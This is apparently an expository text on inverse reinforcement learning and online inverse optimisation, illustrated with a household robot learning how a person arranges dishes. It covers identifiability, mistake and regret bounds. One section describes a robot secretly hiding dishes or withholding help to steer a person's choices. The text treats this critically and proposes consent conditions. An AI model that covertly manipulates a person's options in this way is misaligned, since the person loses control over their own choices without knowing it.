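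An error in the form of the model does more damage because no value of β can correct it. The newcomer in the example based on Chan and colleagues kept the mugs on the top shelf for a week before finding out how tiresome it was. If the robot counts each evening as 4 to 1 evidence for liking the mugs up high, it ends the week at 16,384 to 1. When the newcomer then moves the mugs down, the robot needs another seven evenings to get back to even odds. A wider prior wouldn't have helped much. Every model in an ensemble fitted to whole evenings would have favored the top shelf, since the mugs were there on all seven evenings.

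The robot can at least test its predictions. If it gives the shelf it ranks highest a probability of 90% and the person accepts that shelf only 70% of the time, its model is overconfident, and it should lower β or count each evening as less evidence. This check uses only the corrections the person already makes. However, it covers only the situations that come up, and several values of θ may predict the same choices in all of them.

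## Can a fixed reward be pinned down from behaviour?

More evenings of the same kind cannot separate values of θ that predict the same choices on every one of them. Suppose every blue dish in the house is small, every small dish is blue, and the person puts them all on the bottom shelf. Let $\phi_1$ be the number of blue dishes at the bottom and $\phi_2$ the number of small ones. The two numbers are equal in every possible arrangement, so

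$$\theta_1\phi_1+\theta_2\phi_2 = (\theta_1+\theta_2)\,\phi_1,$$

and only the sum of the weights affects what the person does. Someone with θ = (2, 0), who cares about colour, and someone with θ = (0, 2), who cares about size, behave identically, slips included. A robot that starts out giving colour a probability of 5% will still give it 5% after a thousand evenings.

The ambiguity is harmless until someone brings home a large blue platter, for which the two θs recommend different shelves. The robot then has to guess. Amin and colleagues state the general rule that if some weighted combination of the features has the same total in every available outcome, behaviour may never reveal the component of θ in that direction. Here the combination is $\phi_1-\phi_2$, which is zero in every outcome available before the platter arrives.

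### Differences that never matter

Some differences between reward functions would not matter with any dishes in any kitchen, so a robot doesn't need to resolve them. Amin and colleagues define these differences within their repeated IRL model. In this model, the person acts optimally for the sum of a known task reward $R$ and the fixed θ, which has one number per state.

Two reward functions θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent if, for every environment and every task reward R, θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies. Amin and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when θ and θ′ differ by the same constant in every state.

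The easy half of the proof shows that adding the same amount to every state's reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A policy's value, suitably scaled, is the average reward of the states it visits, weighted by the discounted share of time it spends in each. These shares add up to 1, so adding 5 to every state's reward adds 5 to every policy's scaled value.

For the other half, suppose the difference θ − θ′ is smaller in state $i$ than in state $j$. With the task reward R = −θ′, a person with θ′ values every state at 0, so any policy is optimal for them. A person with θ values each state at θ − θ′, which is less in $i$ than in $j$. If someone in $i$ can either stay or move to $j$ for good, staying is optimal for the person with θ′ but not for the person with θ, so this task distinguishes them.

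Doubling θ is not on the list of harmless changes because the task reward gives the robot a fixed unit of measurement. Doubling keeps the person's own ranking of the shelves the same, but it can change which shelf they choose once the task reward is added. Suppose the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 for the top, middle and bottom shelves, and the task reward adds a bonus of 0.45 for using the top. The person switches from the middle to the top, because the middle was only 0.3 better. With doubled weights the gap is 0.6, so the person stays with the middle.

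Adding the constant doesn't change which policy is best only because every policy runs for the same length of time. If the person could end the evening early, an extra 5 per step would give them a reason to prolong it.

### Five demonstrations for any number of states

If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Amin and colleagues fix the weight of one reference state at 0 and assume the others lie between −1 and 1. In their environment, a person in any other state can stay there or move permanently to the reference state. The robot sets a known bonus or penalty R(s) for each state. If the person stays in state $s$, then θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, and if they leave, it is at most 0. The robot sets R(s) to minus the midpoint of the remaining range for θ(s), so each choice the person makes halves that range.

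The table follows two states whose true weights are 0.3 and −0.7.

| Demonstration | Bonus in A | Person in A | Range for A | Bonus in B | Person in B | Range for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stays | 0 to 1 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | leaves | −0.75 to −0.625 |
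| 5 | −0.3125 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.6875 | leaves | −0.75 to −0.6875 |

After $n$ demonstrations, the midpoint of the range is within $2^{-n}$ of the true value. This bound is 0.0625 after four demonstrations and 0.03125 after five, so five are enough for a tolerance of 0.05. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because the robot searches for all the weights at once.

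This result is weaker than it sounds because each demonstration covers what the person would do from every state, so a larger problem needs longer demonstrations instead of more of them. If each of the 479,001,600 arrangements of twelve dishes is a state, five demonstrations contain about 2.4 billion decisions to stay or leave. A single mistake can also rule out the true θ, as it did with the set of inequalities. If the person in state A had left by mistake in the first demonstration, the robot would never have searched above 0 again.

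### A fixed kitchen with adjustable bonuses

A robot usually can't rebuild the kitchen, but it may be able to change how much the person gains from different arrangements. Amin and colleagues analyse this middle case, in which the environment is fixed and the robot chooses only the task rewards. How accurately the robot can learn θ then depends on how much the available outcomes differ.

They measure this with a score called the spread. Let $X$ be a matrix with one column of feature values for each of $K$ outcomes, and subtract the average column from every column. The spread is the smallest singular value of the result, which measures how much the outcomes vary in the direction where they vary least. If it is above zero, some sequence of task rewards leads to an estimate $\hat\theta$ in which every weight satisfies

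$$|\hat\theta_i-\theta_i| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}(X)},$$

where ε is the smallest shortfall that the person will correct.

Suppose the kitchen has ten blue dishes and ten small ones. The first feature is the share of the blue dishes that are on the bottom shelf, and the second is the same share for the small dishes. Both are divided by 2 to meet a size limit in the theorem. Consider four arrangements, in which the bottom shelf holds neither group, only the blue dishes, only the small dishes, or both groups.

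| Dishes that are both blue and small | Spread | Largest error in a weight | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.4ε | 0.12 |
| Nine | 0.05 | 24ε | 1.2 |
| All ten | 0 | no limit | no limit |

An estimate with an error of 1.2 is useless when the weights lie between −1 and 1. If nine dishes are both blue and small, the person would have to correct shortfalls a tenth the size for the robot to learn as accurately as it would if no dishes were both. If all ten are both, no bonus helps, because any bonus for blue dishes is also a bonus for small ones.

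As before, the proof has the robot pick a task reward that exactly cancels its current estimate of θ, so all outcomes look equally good to it. If the estimate is still too far off, some outcome is better for the person than another by more than ε, and the robot gets a correction if it picks the worse one. But the robot can't tell which is worse. The theorem shows that some sequence of choices leads to an accurate estimate, but not how to find that sequence.

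### When the robot's own actions change the choices

A robot that works beside someone changes their options by doing its share. If it fills the bottom shelf with pots, the person can put the cup only on the middle or top shelf. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, build their method on this effect. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy. The person, who alone knows the shared reward, sees that policy and responds with their own. The robot then observes either the person's complete policy or a single run of it. By choosing its own policy, the robot in effect designs the environment in which the person acts.

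An optimal partner's behaviour can reveal the reward only up to an added constant and a positive scale, because there are no task rewards here to provide a unit. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that one episode can reveal everything else if the robot can create any environment and the partner responds optimally.

The construction infers relative values from the swaps a partner turns down. Suppose the top, middle and bottom shelves are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. In one decision, the partner can give up some chance of an extreme shelf (top or bottom with equal probability) for the same chance of the middle shelf. A second decision offers the reverse swap. A partner who turns down both must be indifferent, so the middle shelf is worth exactly halfway between the other two. In a third decision, the partner refuses to give up the bottom shelf for the top one, which shows that the bottom is better.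 Only the zero point and the unit of the reward are still unknown.

To set up the swaps, however, the robot must already know that the middle shelf is worth half. Kleine Büning and colleagues therefore conclude only that the robot can check in a single episode whether a guess about the reward is right. Even this check depends on how the partner breaks ties. If the partner accepts one of the swaps out of indifference, a range of values for the middle shelf remains possible. More generally, if a partner strictly prefers every choice they make, a slightly different reward would explain the same choices, so one optimal response can determine the reward exactly only if there are ties.

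The practical algorithm doesn't need ideal environments. It keeps every reward function that fits all the responses so far, picks one, and plays the best policy for it, so the robot never acts purely to run a test. A wrong guess often leads the robot to act in a way that draws an unexpected response, which rules the guess out. If every harmful guess can be exposed this way and the partner breaks ties at random, the average shortfall goes to zero. For partners who make Boltzmann errors, a second version keeps a joint posterior over the reward and β.

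The researchers tested both versions in a 7 × 7 maze of locked doors and on randomly generated tasks with 200 states. In the maze, the robot unlocked two of the four doors around a cart at each step, and a simulated partner tried to move the cart towards three prizes whose locations only the partner knew. The researchers compared both versions with a learner that saw the partner respond only to the robot's first policy, as in ordinary IRL.

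With an optimal partner, the interactive robot's shortfall dropped well below the other learner's after only a few episodes. With a partner who made errors and revealed only single runs, more data from the same environment improved the estimate, but data from new environments helped much more. These averages come from only five and ten runs, and every partner followed the choice model the robot assumed. The partners also knew the robot's whole policy in advance, which would be difficult for a person in a kitchen.

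### Why a second environment helps

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what a single environment leaves open. Their person follows the Boltzmann model with Q-values in the exponent, and the robot knows β, the environment and the probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. Even then, the robot can pick any number $v(s)$ it likes for each state, and the reward

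$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

will produce precisely the observed behaviour. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only 400 independent numbers, and 100 remain free.

The freedom arises because behaviour depends on both what an action is worth now and what it makes possible later. Suppose a person clears the bottom shelf and then puts plates on it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Clearing the shelf might be worth 0 to them, putting plates there 1, and leaving it empty 0. Those values could also be 0.9, 0 and −1. The second reward moves the value of the plates one step earlier, and both rewards predict the same probability for every choice.

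Now suppose a flatmate moves in who immediately fills any cleared shelf. Clearing the shelf is then pointless under the first reward but still worth 0.9 under the second. If the person stops clearing it, the robot can rule out the second reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough, and that behaviour under two different discount factors can also identify it. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of such early or late payments. Identification fails if one set of payments in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one. In this case β fixes the scale, so no task reward is needed to do so. For example, someone who often picks the wrong one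 of two shelves can't care much about the difference between them.

### Checking whether the environments differ enough

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. They combine the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments into one matrix and compute its rank (the number of linearly independent columns). For a task with $n$ states, the two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2n - 1$. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states, the rank was the required 35 every time. A pair of 10 × 10 grids also passed, even though they differed only in how often a move did not go as intended.

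However, no number of environments is enough to determine θ if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. The person may like rainy evenings better than dry ones, but this never affects where they put a dish, so the robot can't learn it. This is harmless in the kitchen, but it would matter if the same θ were later used by a robot that also controls something the person had never been able to influence, such as the room's temperature.

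Rolland and colleagues therefore aim for less than full identification. If a person's behaviour in two environments fits several rewards, and seeing them act in a third would not rule any of these out, then planning with any of them gives optimal behaviour in the third. The researchers tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent. After data from four environments with different winds, further environments gave no more information about the reward. The robot still hadn't identified the reward, but it could plan optimally for new wind patterns.

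Restricting the reward to a short list of features can also resolve the ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, the rank was 552, but identifying the reward required 799. Once the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of three given features, the data determined it exactly. Early and late rewards like those for the plates are possible only if the features can express them. The restriction also helps the household robot, provided its features are right.

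### Almost enough is sometimes not enough

The rank test assumes that the robot knows the person's action probabilities exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the test can be badly misleading when the robot estimates these probabilities from a finite number of demonstrations.

Their example has two states and two actions, and the person gets a reward of 1 in one of the states. In the first environment, the actions don't affect the next state, so the person chooses at random and any reward that depends only on the state fits the behaviour perfectly. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. The two environments together pass the rank test however tiny that effect is, but a robot that wrongly concludes that the person dislikes the rewarding state can still explain the data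 almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter a great deal, planning with this wrong reward leads to a shortfall of about 4.81, when a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has its own set of changes to the reward that leave behaviour unaffected, and the angle ω measures how differently two such sets lie. (Formally, it is the second principal angle. The first is always zero, because adding a constant is harmless everywhere.) If the learned reward explains both people's behaviour with a shortfall of at most $\hat\varepsilon$, then in any other environment the robot's shortfall is at most

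$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\omega/2)},$$

where η and σ depend on the choice model and the range of possible rewards. At an angle of 60 degrees, the sine term multiplies the error by 4. At 6 degrees it multiplies it by 365.

The other constants are much worse. With γ = 0.9, β = 1, two actions and rewards of at most 1, two of the factors alone multiply the error by about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the bound as a worst case. The bound also gets worse as the person becomes more consistent, because someone who rarely slips reveals little about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

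A more limited guarantee has been proved for learning in a single environment. A reward learned in one kitchen carries over to another if the two are similar enough. If the only difference is that one shelf has moved slightly, the robot may still perform well without having identified the true reward.

They tested the theory in a grid with wind from two directions, one for each expert. When stronger wind made the two environments more different, the learned reward worked better in two new grids, one with wind from a third direction and one with no wind but reassigned actions. The smallest datasets had 1,000 demonstrations from each expert. At one demonstration a night, collecting one expert's data would take nearly three years.

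### When may the robot set the tasks?

The strongest of these results give the robot control over what the person does. Amin and colleagues call a free choice of tasks a "strong assumption", and Kleine Büning and colleagues call the ability to create any environment "very strong". Both remarks are about what a robot is able to do. Whether it should be allowed to do it is a separate question, which arises even when the robot has much weaker powers.

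A robot that can't tell whether a person sorts dishes by colour or by size could try to find out in three ways. It could hold up a small white cup and ask where it goes, pass the person that cup early in the evening while every shelf still has room, or hide most of the dishes for a week and put out a selection designed to separate the two explanations. Asking requires one answer from the person, who knows what it is for. Changing the order adds almost no work, since the cup had to be put away anyway. Hiding the dishes makes the person's week worse to improve the robot's estimate, and it works only as long as they don't know why it is happening.

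Researchers often hide an experiment's purpose from participants because people who know it may behave differently. That is a weak reason for secrecy in a kitchen, where a person who knows what the robot is trying to learn can just tell it. In interactive IRL, the partner sees the robot's policy before acting but may not know that the robot is learning from their response. For example, they may know that the bottom shelf will be full tonight without having agreed to a test.

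These methods also demand effort from the person. Binary search, by design, presents choices between options that are almost equally good. A wrong choice does the person little harm, but making dozens of such choices is tedious, and the later answers change the robot's behaviour less and less. Even the supervision in the repeated model may be a burden. Amin and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect the person to say whether the robot's policy was good enough. In the published reviews of their paper for the NIPS 2017 conference, one reviewer replied that a concrete example would support this better.

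A robot may also limit people's options to help them. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the best policy for helping someone who makes mistakes may be to make one of their alternatives worse. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between a route worth 2 and another worth 1 with the robot's help and 0 without it. If the robot would help on the second route, the person takes the first 73% of the time and gets an average reward of 1.73. If the robot wouldn't help, the person takes the first route 88% of the time and gets an average of 1.76. A robot that maximises the person's reward will therefore withhold its help. This calculation gives no value to having a choice, and it assumes that the robot knows the reward. A robot that is still learning the reward may worsen the option the person wanted.

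Setting someone tasks to learn their preferences seems acceptable if they have agreed to it, can stop at any time without losing the robot's help, and end up doing roughly what they would have done anyway. The result should also be able to change something the robot will do. Agreeing to a few odd requests about cups doesn't mean agreeing to be tested on everything else an assistant could try to learn. For example, to find out how much someone values their privacy, it should ask them rather than arrange for a neighbour to see their letters.

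The robot can often wait for the environment to change. Rolland and colleagues point out that their results also apply to one person in an environment that changes over time, as long as the person adapts and the reward stays the same. A household changes when guests come, shelves break or people buy new dishes. Waiting is slower than testing, and the robot still can't tell how much each feature contributes to the reward if the features always occur together.

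## How many errors must the assistant make before it has learned?

A robot that can't tell whether a person sorts dishes by colour or by size only needs to sort the dishes that turn up correctly. So a household doesn't need the robot to learn the true θ, only to stop making errors eventually, or at least to keep their total small. Several algorithms guarantee this even if an adversary picks the hardest possible dishes.

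Researchers count errors in two ways. A mistake is a round in which the robot's choice falls short of the person's best choice by more than a tolerance ε. Regret is the sum of all shortfalls, however small.

### Cutting away wrong preferences

Amin and colleagues use a repeated model in which the person gives a demonstration only after the assistant makes a mistake. They treat each task as a menu whose options are policies. Each option has a list of features φ, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The option's value to the person is (θ + R) · φ, where θ holds d unknown weights, each between −1 and 1, and R holds the known weights of the task reward.

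The robot keeps a region that contains every θ it still considers possible. The region is an ellipsoid, which is a ball stretched or squashed along its axes (an ellipse if there are two weights). In each task, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot takes the centre c of the ellipsoid as its estimate and picks the option with the highest (c + R) · φ.
2. If the person accepts the choice, the ellipsoid stays as it is.
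3. If the person corrects it, the robot computes the difference δ between the features of the person's choice and those of its own. It then cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and keeps the half where (θ − c) · δ is at least 0.
4. It wraps the smallest possible ellipsoid around that half and uses the new centre in the next task.

Wrapping the remaining region in an ellipsoid brings back some θs that the cut had excluded, but it keeps the description short. With ten weights, an ellipsoid always takes 65 numbers to describe, whereas the exact region would gain another face with every mistake.

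Suppose the true weights for colour and reach are (1, 0.5), the tolerance is 0.1 and there is no task reward. The first region is a circle centred on (0, 0). Those weights give every shelf the same score, and the robot happens to put the blue bowl on the middle shelf, which is easy to reach. The person moves it to the bottom shelf, next to the other blue dishes. The robot drops every θ that gives more weight to reach than to colour, and the region's centre moves to (0.33, −0.33).

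The robot now acts as if the person disliked easy reach, so it puts a white cup on the top shelf. The person moves the cup to the middle shelf. This correction rules out every θ with a reach weight below −0.33, and the centre moves to (0.56, 0.11). Both weights are still far from their true values, but the robot ranks the shelves as the person does and makes no more mistakes with dishes like these.

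### Why the mistakes run out

After a mistake, the person's choice is better than the robot's by more than ε under the true weights, but no better under the robot's estimate:

$$(\theta+R)\cdot\delta > \varepsilon, \qquad (c+R)\cdot\delta \le 0 .$$

Subtracting one from the other gives (θ − c) · δ > ε. The task reward cancels, so it can change from task to task as long as the robot knows it. The true θ always lies in the half that the robot keeps. The feature lists of two options differ by at most 2 in total, so the robot also keeps every allowed θ whose weights are each within ε/2 of the true ones.

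The region therefore can't shrink below a certain size, yet it shrinks with every mistake. A standard result on ellipsoids says that each cut and wrap multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, which for ten weights means a loss of at least 4.4%. The region starts as a ball of radius √d and always contains a ball of radius ε/4. (The radius is ε/4 instead of ε/2 because the true θ may sit in a corner of the allowed cube.) Comparing the two volumes limits the number of mistakes M:

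$$\frac{M}{2(d+1)} \le d\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. A household that corrects the robot twice an evening would take almost a year and a half to reach it. Halving the tolerance adds only 152 mistakes, because ε appears inside the logarithm. For two weights the limit is 48, but the robot in the example needed only two mistakes. An easy series of dishes can therefore keep the number of mistakes far below the limit.

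The limit doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. The last one could come after twenty years without any, when a new kind of task arises. Amin and colleagues also prove that if no possible task could cause the robot to make another mistake, each of its weights is within ε of the true value. But a robot that doesn't choose its tasks can't bring this about or tell whether it has happened.

### How many mistakes are unavoidable?

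A better algorithm could make fewer errors, but it could not avoid them entirely. Amin and colleagues construct an adversary that draws each weight at random between −1 and 1 and tests one weight per round. The robot must either take an option with a single feature or leave it, and the adversary sets the task reward so that the two choices look equally good given what the robot has learned. Any robot therefore chooses wrongly half the time. After one round per weight, the range of possible values for each weight has halved, and the adversary tests them all again.

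This forces the assistant to make a number of mistakes that grows like d log(1/ε). With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the assistant makes about a dozen mistakes on average, because most errors in later passes are too small to count. The number grows with d because the adversary tests the weights one at a time, whereas each demonstration in the binary search tested them all.

Between a dozen and 1,065 there is a lot of room. Amin and colleagues leave open which end is closer to the truth.

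### When the person shows one run

The analysis so far assumes that a demonstration reveals how much of each feature the person's best policy collects on average. But people usually show the robot a single run, and its outcome depends partly on luck. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person check individual actions. An action counts as a mistake if its value is more than ε below that of the best action in the same state.

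The person then demonstrates from the state where the robot made the error. If they started again from the beginning, they might never reach that state, and the demonstration would give no information about the error. It could even, by bad luck, earn less reward than the robot's run.

When the robot sees only single runs, it collects a batch of mistakes before each cut to average out chance variation. For a task with ten states, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the paper's formula gives batches of 34. This raises the limit on mistakes from about a thousand to tens of thousands. A learner with a model of how the person chooses could learn from each run immediately.

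### Adding up the shortfalls

A robot that falls short by 0.09 every evening makes no mistakes at a tolerance of 0.1, but the person still loses 0.09 each time. Online inverse linear optimisation counts these losses. In each round, the learner gets a menu of options, recommends one and then sees which one the expert chooses. Its loss is the shortfall, θ · δ, but it isn't told how large that is. Usually θ and each option's feature list are scaled to have length at most 1, so a single shortfall is at most 2.

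Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider (2017), in *Emulating the Expert*, showed that the learner's regret grows no faster than the square root of T, the number of rounds. One of their methods is online gradient descent, which in this setting is the simple rule for corrections, θ̂ + αδ, with an extra step that keeps the estimate within the allowed region. The proof follows the distance between the estimate and the truth:

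$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta\|^2 = \|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2 - 2\alpha\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\cdot\delta + \alpha^2\|\delta\|^2 .$$

The learner's choice was best under its own estimate, so θ̂ · δ is at most 0, and the shortfall is at most (θ − θ̂) · δ. The squared distance starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, and δ has a length of at most 2. Adding up T rounds gives

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{2\alpha} + 2\alpha T = 2\sqrt T \quad\text{for } \alpha = \frac{1}{2\sqrt T}.$$

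If the simple rule starts from zero and skips the extra step, the step size doesn't affect its choices, so the same formula for the limit holds for every T. At twelve dishes an evening, a year has 4,380 rounds, and the limit on the total shortfall is 132 after one year and 419 after ten. The total may keep growing even though the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

### From √T to a fixed total

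The square root is the best possible rate for online linear problems in general, where the feedback can be arbitrary. Here the expert's choices are all based on the same θ, so each one rules out part of the remaining region of possible θ. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel used this to reduce regret to order d⁴ log T in 2021, and Gollapudi and colleagues reached d log T in the same year. Both methods base their recommendations on a central point of the remaining region, and finding that point takes more computation every round.

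*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) achieves a bound of d log T with a fixed amount of computation per round. Its method, the online Newton step, keeps a matrix of how much the learner has found out in each direction. As with the Kalman filter for the robot arm, the estimate moves furthest in the directions that corrections have tested least.

Gollapudi and colleagues had also found a limit that doesn't depend on T, but it grew exponentially with the number of weights. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) still listed a practical limit of this kind as an open problem in February 2026. In August, *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gave one of order d. Its method combines votes from a huge number of tests on each option, and that number grows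 too quickly for anyone to run the method for long.

In September 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues made regret of order d practical in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*. They use the case of a single weight to show how the logarithm disappears. The sum of the squared steps controls the regret. If each correction adds a fixed amount to the record, the squared steps shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, and their sum grows without limit. If the addition grows along with the record in the right way, the squared steps shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, and their sum never exceeds 1.65.

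Later the same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reached order √d with a randomised method. No algorithm can improve on this order. An adversary can offer two options in each of the first d rounds, one with a value of 1 for a new feature and one with −1. The true weight of each feature is 1/√d or −1/√d, at random. Earlier rounds don't help the learner choose, so it is wrong half the time, and each error adds 2/√d to the regret. After d rounds, the expected regret is √d.

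However, Sakaue's guarantee has a constant of about two million, so it beats the guarantee of Cai, Gupta and colleagues only when there are more than ten billion weights. The method also has no known limit on its running time that is polynomial in the number of weights and rounds. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, October 2026) removed both problems with a deterministic method whose regret is at most 12.75√d.

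The table gives the limits on regret for ten weights, where the constants are known.

| Method | Order of growth | Limit for ten weights | Practical to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, 2017 | √T | 132 after one year, 419 after ten | yes |
| Multiscale vote, August 2026 | d | 98 | no |
| Variable metric, September 2026 | d | 208 | yes |
| Matrix weights, September 2026 | √d | 6.6 million | no |
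| Revocable metric, October 2026 | √d | 40 | yes |
| Least possible | √d | 3.2 | |

The simple rule has a better guarantee than the variable metric for the first two and a half years. The revocable metric overtakes the simple rule after about a month. These figures are worst cases, so they don't show which method would make fewer errors in an ordinary kitchen.

Automated systems built on Google's Gemini models found the main proofs in both Google Research papers, the September one on the variable metric and the October one. The researchers then checked the proofs themselves. Gupta and colleagues also report a version verified in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

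### Taking back old certainty

The method of Cai, Gupta and colleagues never deletes anything from its record. Each correction increases the learner's certainty in one direction, which shortens its later steps there. If the estimate is still far from the truth in that direction, the steps shrink too early. To limit this effect, the method gives each entry in the record little weight and keeps each step short, of order 1/d, so it takes longer to reach the truth.

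Gupta and colleagues use heavier entries and longer steps, initially of length 1/(3√d). On their own, the heavier entries could permanently keep the estimate far from the person's true weights. Suppose a person has 100 weights, with colour at 1 and the rest at 0, and every correction so far has pointed towards colour. The first step moves the estimate for colour by 0.033, and each later step is 8/9 as long as the one before. The steps add up to 0.3, so the estimate can never exceed that. If a task then adds a known penalty of 0.5 on colour, the robot avoids matching colours even though the person still wants them, and further corrections cannot change this.

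The October method therefore gives each entry a band around the estimate at the time of the correction. The entry counts while the estimate stays inside the band. As soon as the estimate leaves it, the learner revokes the entry and takes longer steps in that direction again. Revoking the entry removes only the certainty. It doesn't undo the movement that the correction caused or rule out any θ.

The proof again follows the squared distance to θ, this time in units that depend on the record. Adding an entry increases this distance, and revoking it later gives most of the increase back. The part that remains is small enough for the progress made in that round to cover it. Entries that the learner never revokes do leave a cost, but their total is limited because a budget that starts at d has to pay for all of them. With step parameter α and corrections scaled to length 1, the accounts come to

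$$\alpha\cdot\text{total loss} \le 1 + \tfrac{81}{8}\,d\,\alpha^2 .$$

At α = 1/(3√d), the right-hand side is 17/8, so the total loss is at most 6.375√d. Real corrections can have length up to 2, which doubles the bound to 12.75√d.

The learner keeps an explicit estimate of θ that a robot can use to plan new tasks, whereas the methods of Dewasurendra and Sakaue recommend options without committing to an estimate. The learner needs more computation than the variable metric does because it has to track which entries still apply.

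### From regret to mistakes

Regret and mistakes seem hard to compare, partly because the two lines of work use different scales. The following calculation is not in any of these papers, but it uses only their theorems. It applies the October method to the problem of Amin and colleagues, with the robot updating only after a mistake.

The robot picks the best option under θ̂ + R, so the subtraction used for the ellipsoid again cancels the task reward and gives (θ − θ̂) · δ > ε after each mistake. The theorem of Gupta and colleagues applies to corrections scaled to length 1. On the scale of Amin and colleagues, δ has length at most 2, so after rescaling, each mistake contributes a loss of more than ε/2.

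The theorem limits the total loss to 6.375 r√d, where r is the greatest possible length of θ. With every weight between −1 and 1, r is √d, so the total is at most 6.375d. Dividing by ε/2 gives

$$M < \frac{12.75\,d}{\varepsilon}.$$

The simple rule also has a guaranteed limit on its mistakes. If its step size is ε/4 and it updates only after mistakes, it makes at most 4d/ε² mistakes, by the distance argument above.

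| Weights | Tolerance | Ellipsoid | Revocable metric | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 48 | 255 | 800 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,065 | 1,275 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 28,800 | 6,375 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 12,750 | 400,000 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the revocable metric has the better guarantee with 12 or more weights. The ellipsoid is better with few weights or a very small tolerance. At 50 weights, even the simple rule beats the ellipsoid, which loses only 1% of its volume with each mistake.

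A starting estimate trained on other people lowers these limits, because r can then stand for the distance from that estimate to the true θ. If the robot knows that its starting estimate is within 0.5 of the true θ, the limit for ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1 falls from 1,275 mistakes to about 200 with the revocable metric. With the ellipsoid it falls only from 1,065 to about 660, because that limit grows only with the logarithm of the first region's size.

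Regret can stay limited even if the errors never stop. For example, an infinite series of shortfalls of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on adds up to less than 2. The errors are only guaranteed to stop if the best option beats the others by some minimum margin or the menus have a special structure. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that the learner departs from the expert's choice only finitely often if such a margin exists and the options consist of whole numbers. That could apply to arranging a cupboard, where a dish is either in a place or not. Oki and Sakaue bound the number of imperfect recommendations at order d log d for menus with a certain exchange property, such as all the ways of picking five dishes out of twelve.

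Household tasks also rarely come from an adversary. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, assume that each task is an independent random draw from the same source. The expected shortfall in round t is then at most a constant times d/t. With ten weights, this limit is a hundredth of the constant by the thousandth dish. A household can use the per-round limit to judge what to expect from tomorrow's dish, which isn't possible with a limit on the total. However, the sum of these limits over T rounds grows like d log T instead of staying fixed.

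The dishes may also vary in fewer ways than the robot has weights. Cai, Gupta and colleagues show that if all the differences δ lie in a space of k dimensions, a version of their method has a regret of at most 84k, even without being given k beforehand. For a robot with 625 weights whose corrections vary in only ten directions, the bound is 840. The robot never learns the other directions, but it doesn't need them unless the dishes change.

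### When the person doesn't choose the best option

Most of these guarantees assume that the reward is linear in the known features, that θ never changes and that the person always picks the best option. The ellipsoid algorithm needs the last assumption because one suboptimal choice by the person can rule out the true θ.

The newer methods require much less of the person's choices. The two Google methods only require each choice to be at least as good as the robot's recommendation, judged by the person's own reward. Someone who moves the bowl from a bad shelf to a mediocre one still gives valid feedback. The regret then measures how far the robot falls short of what the person did, which may not be the best they could have done.

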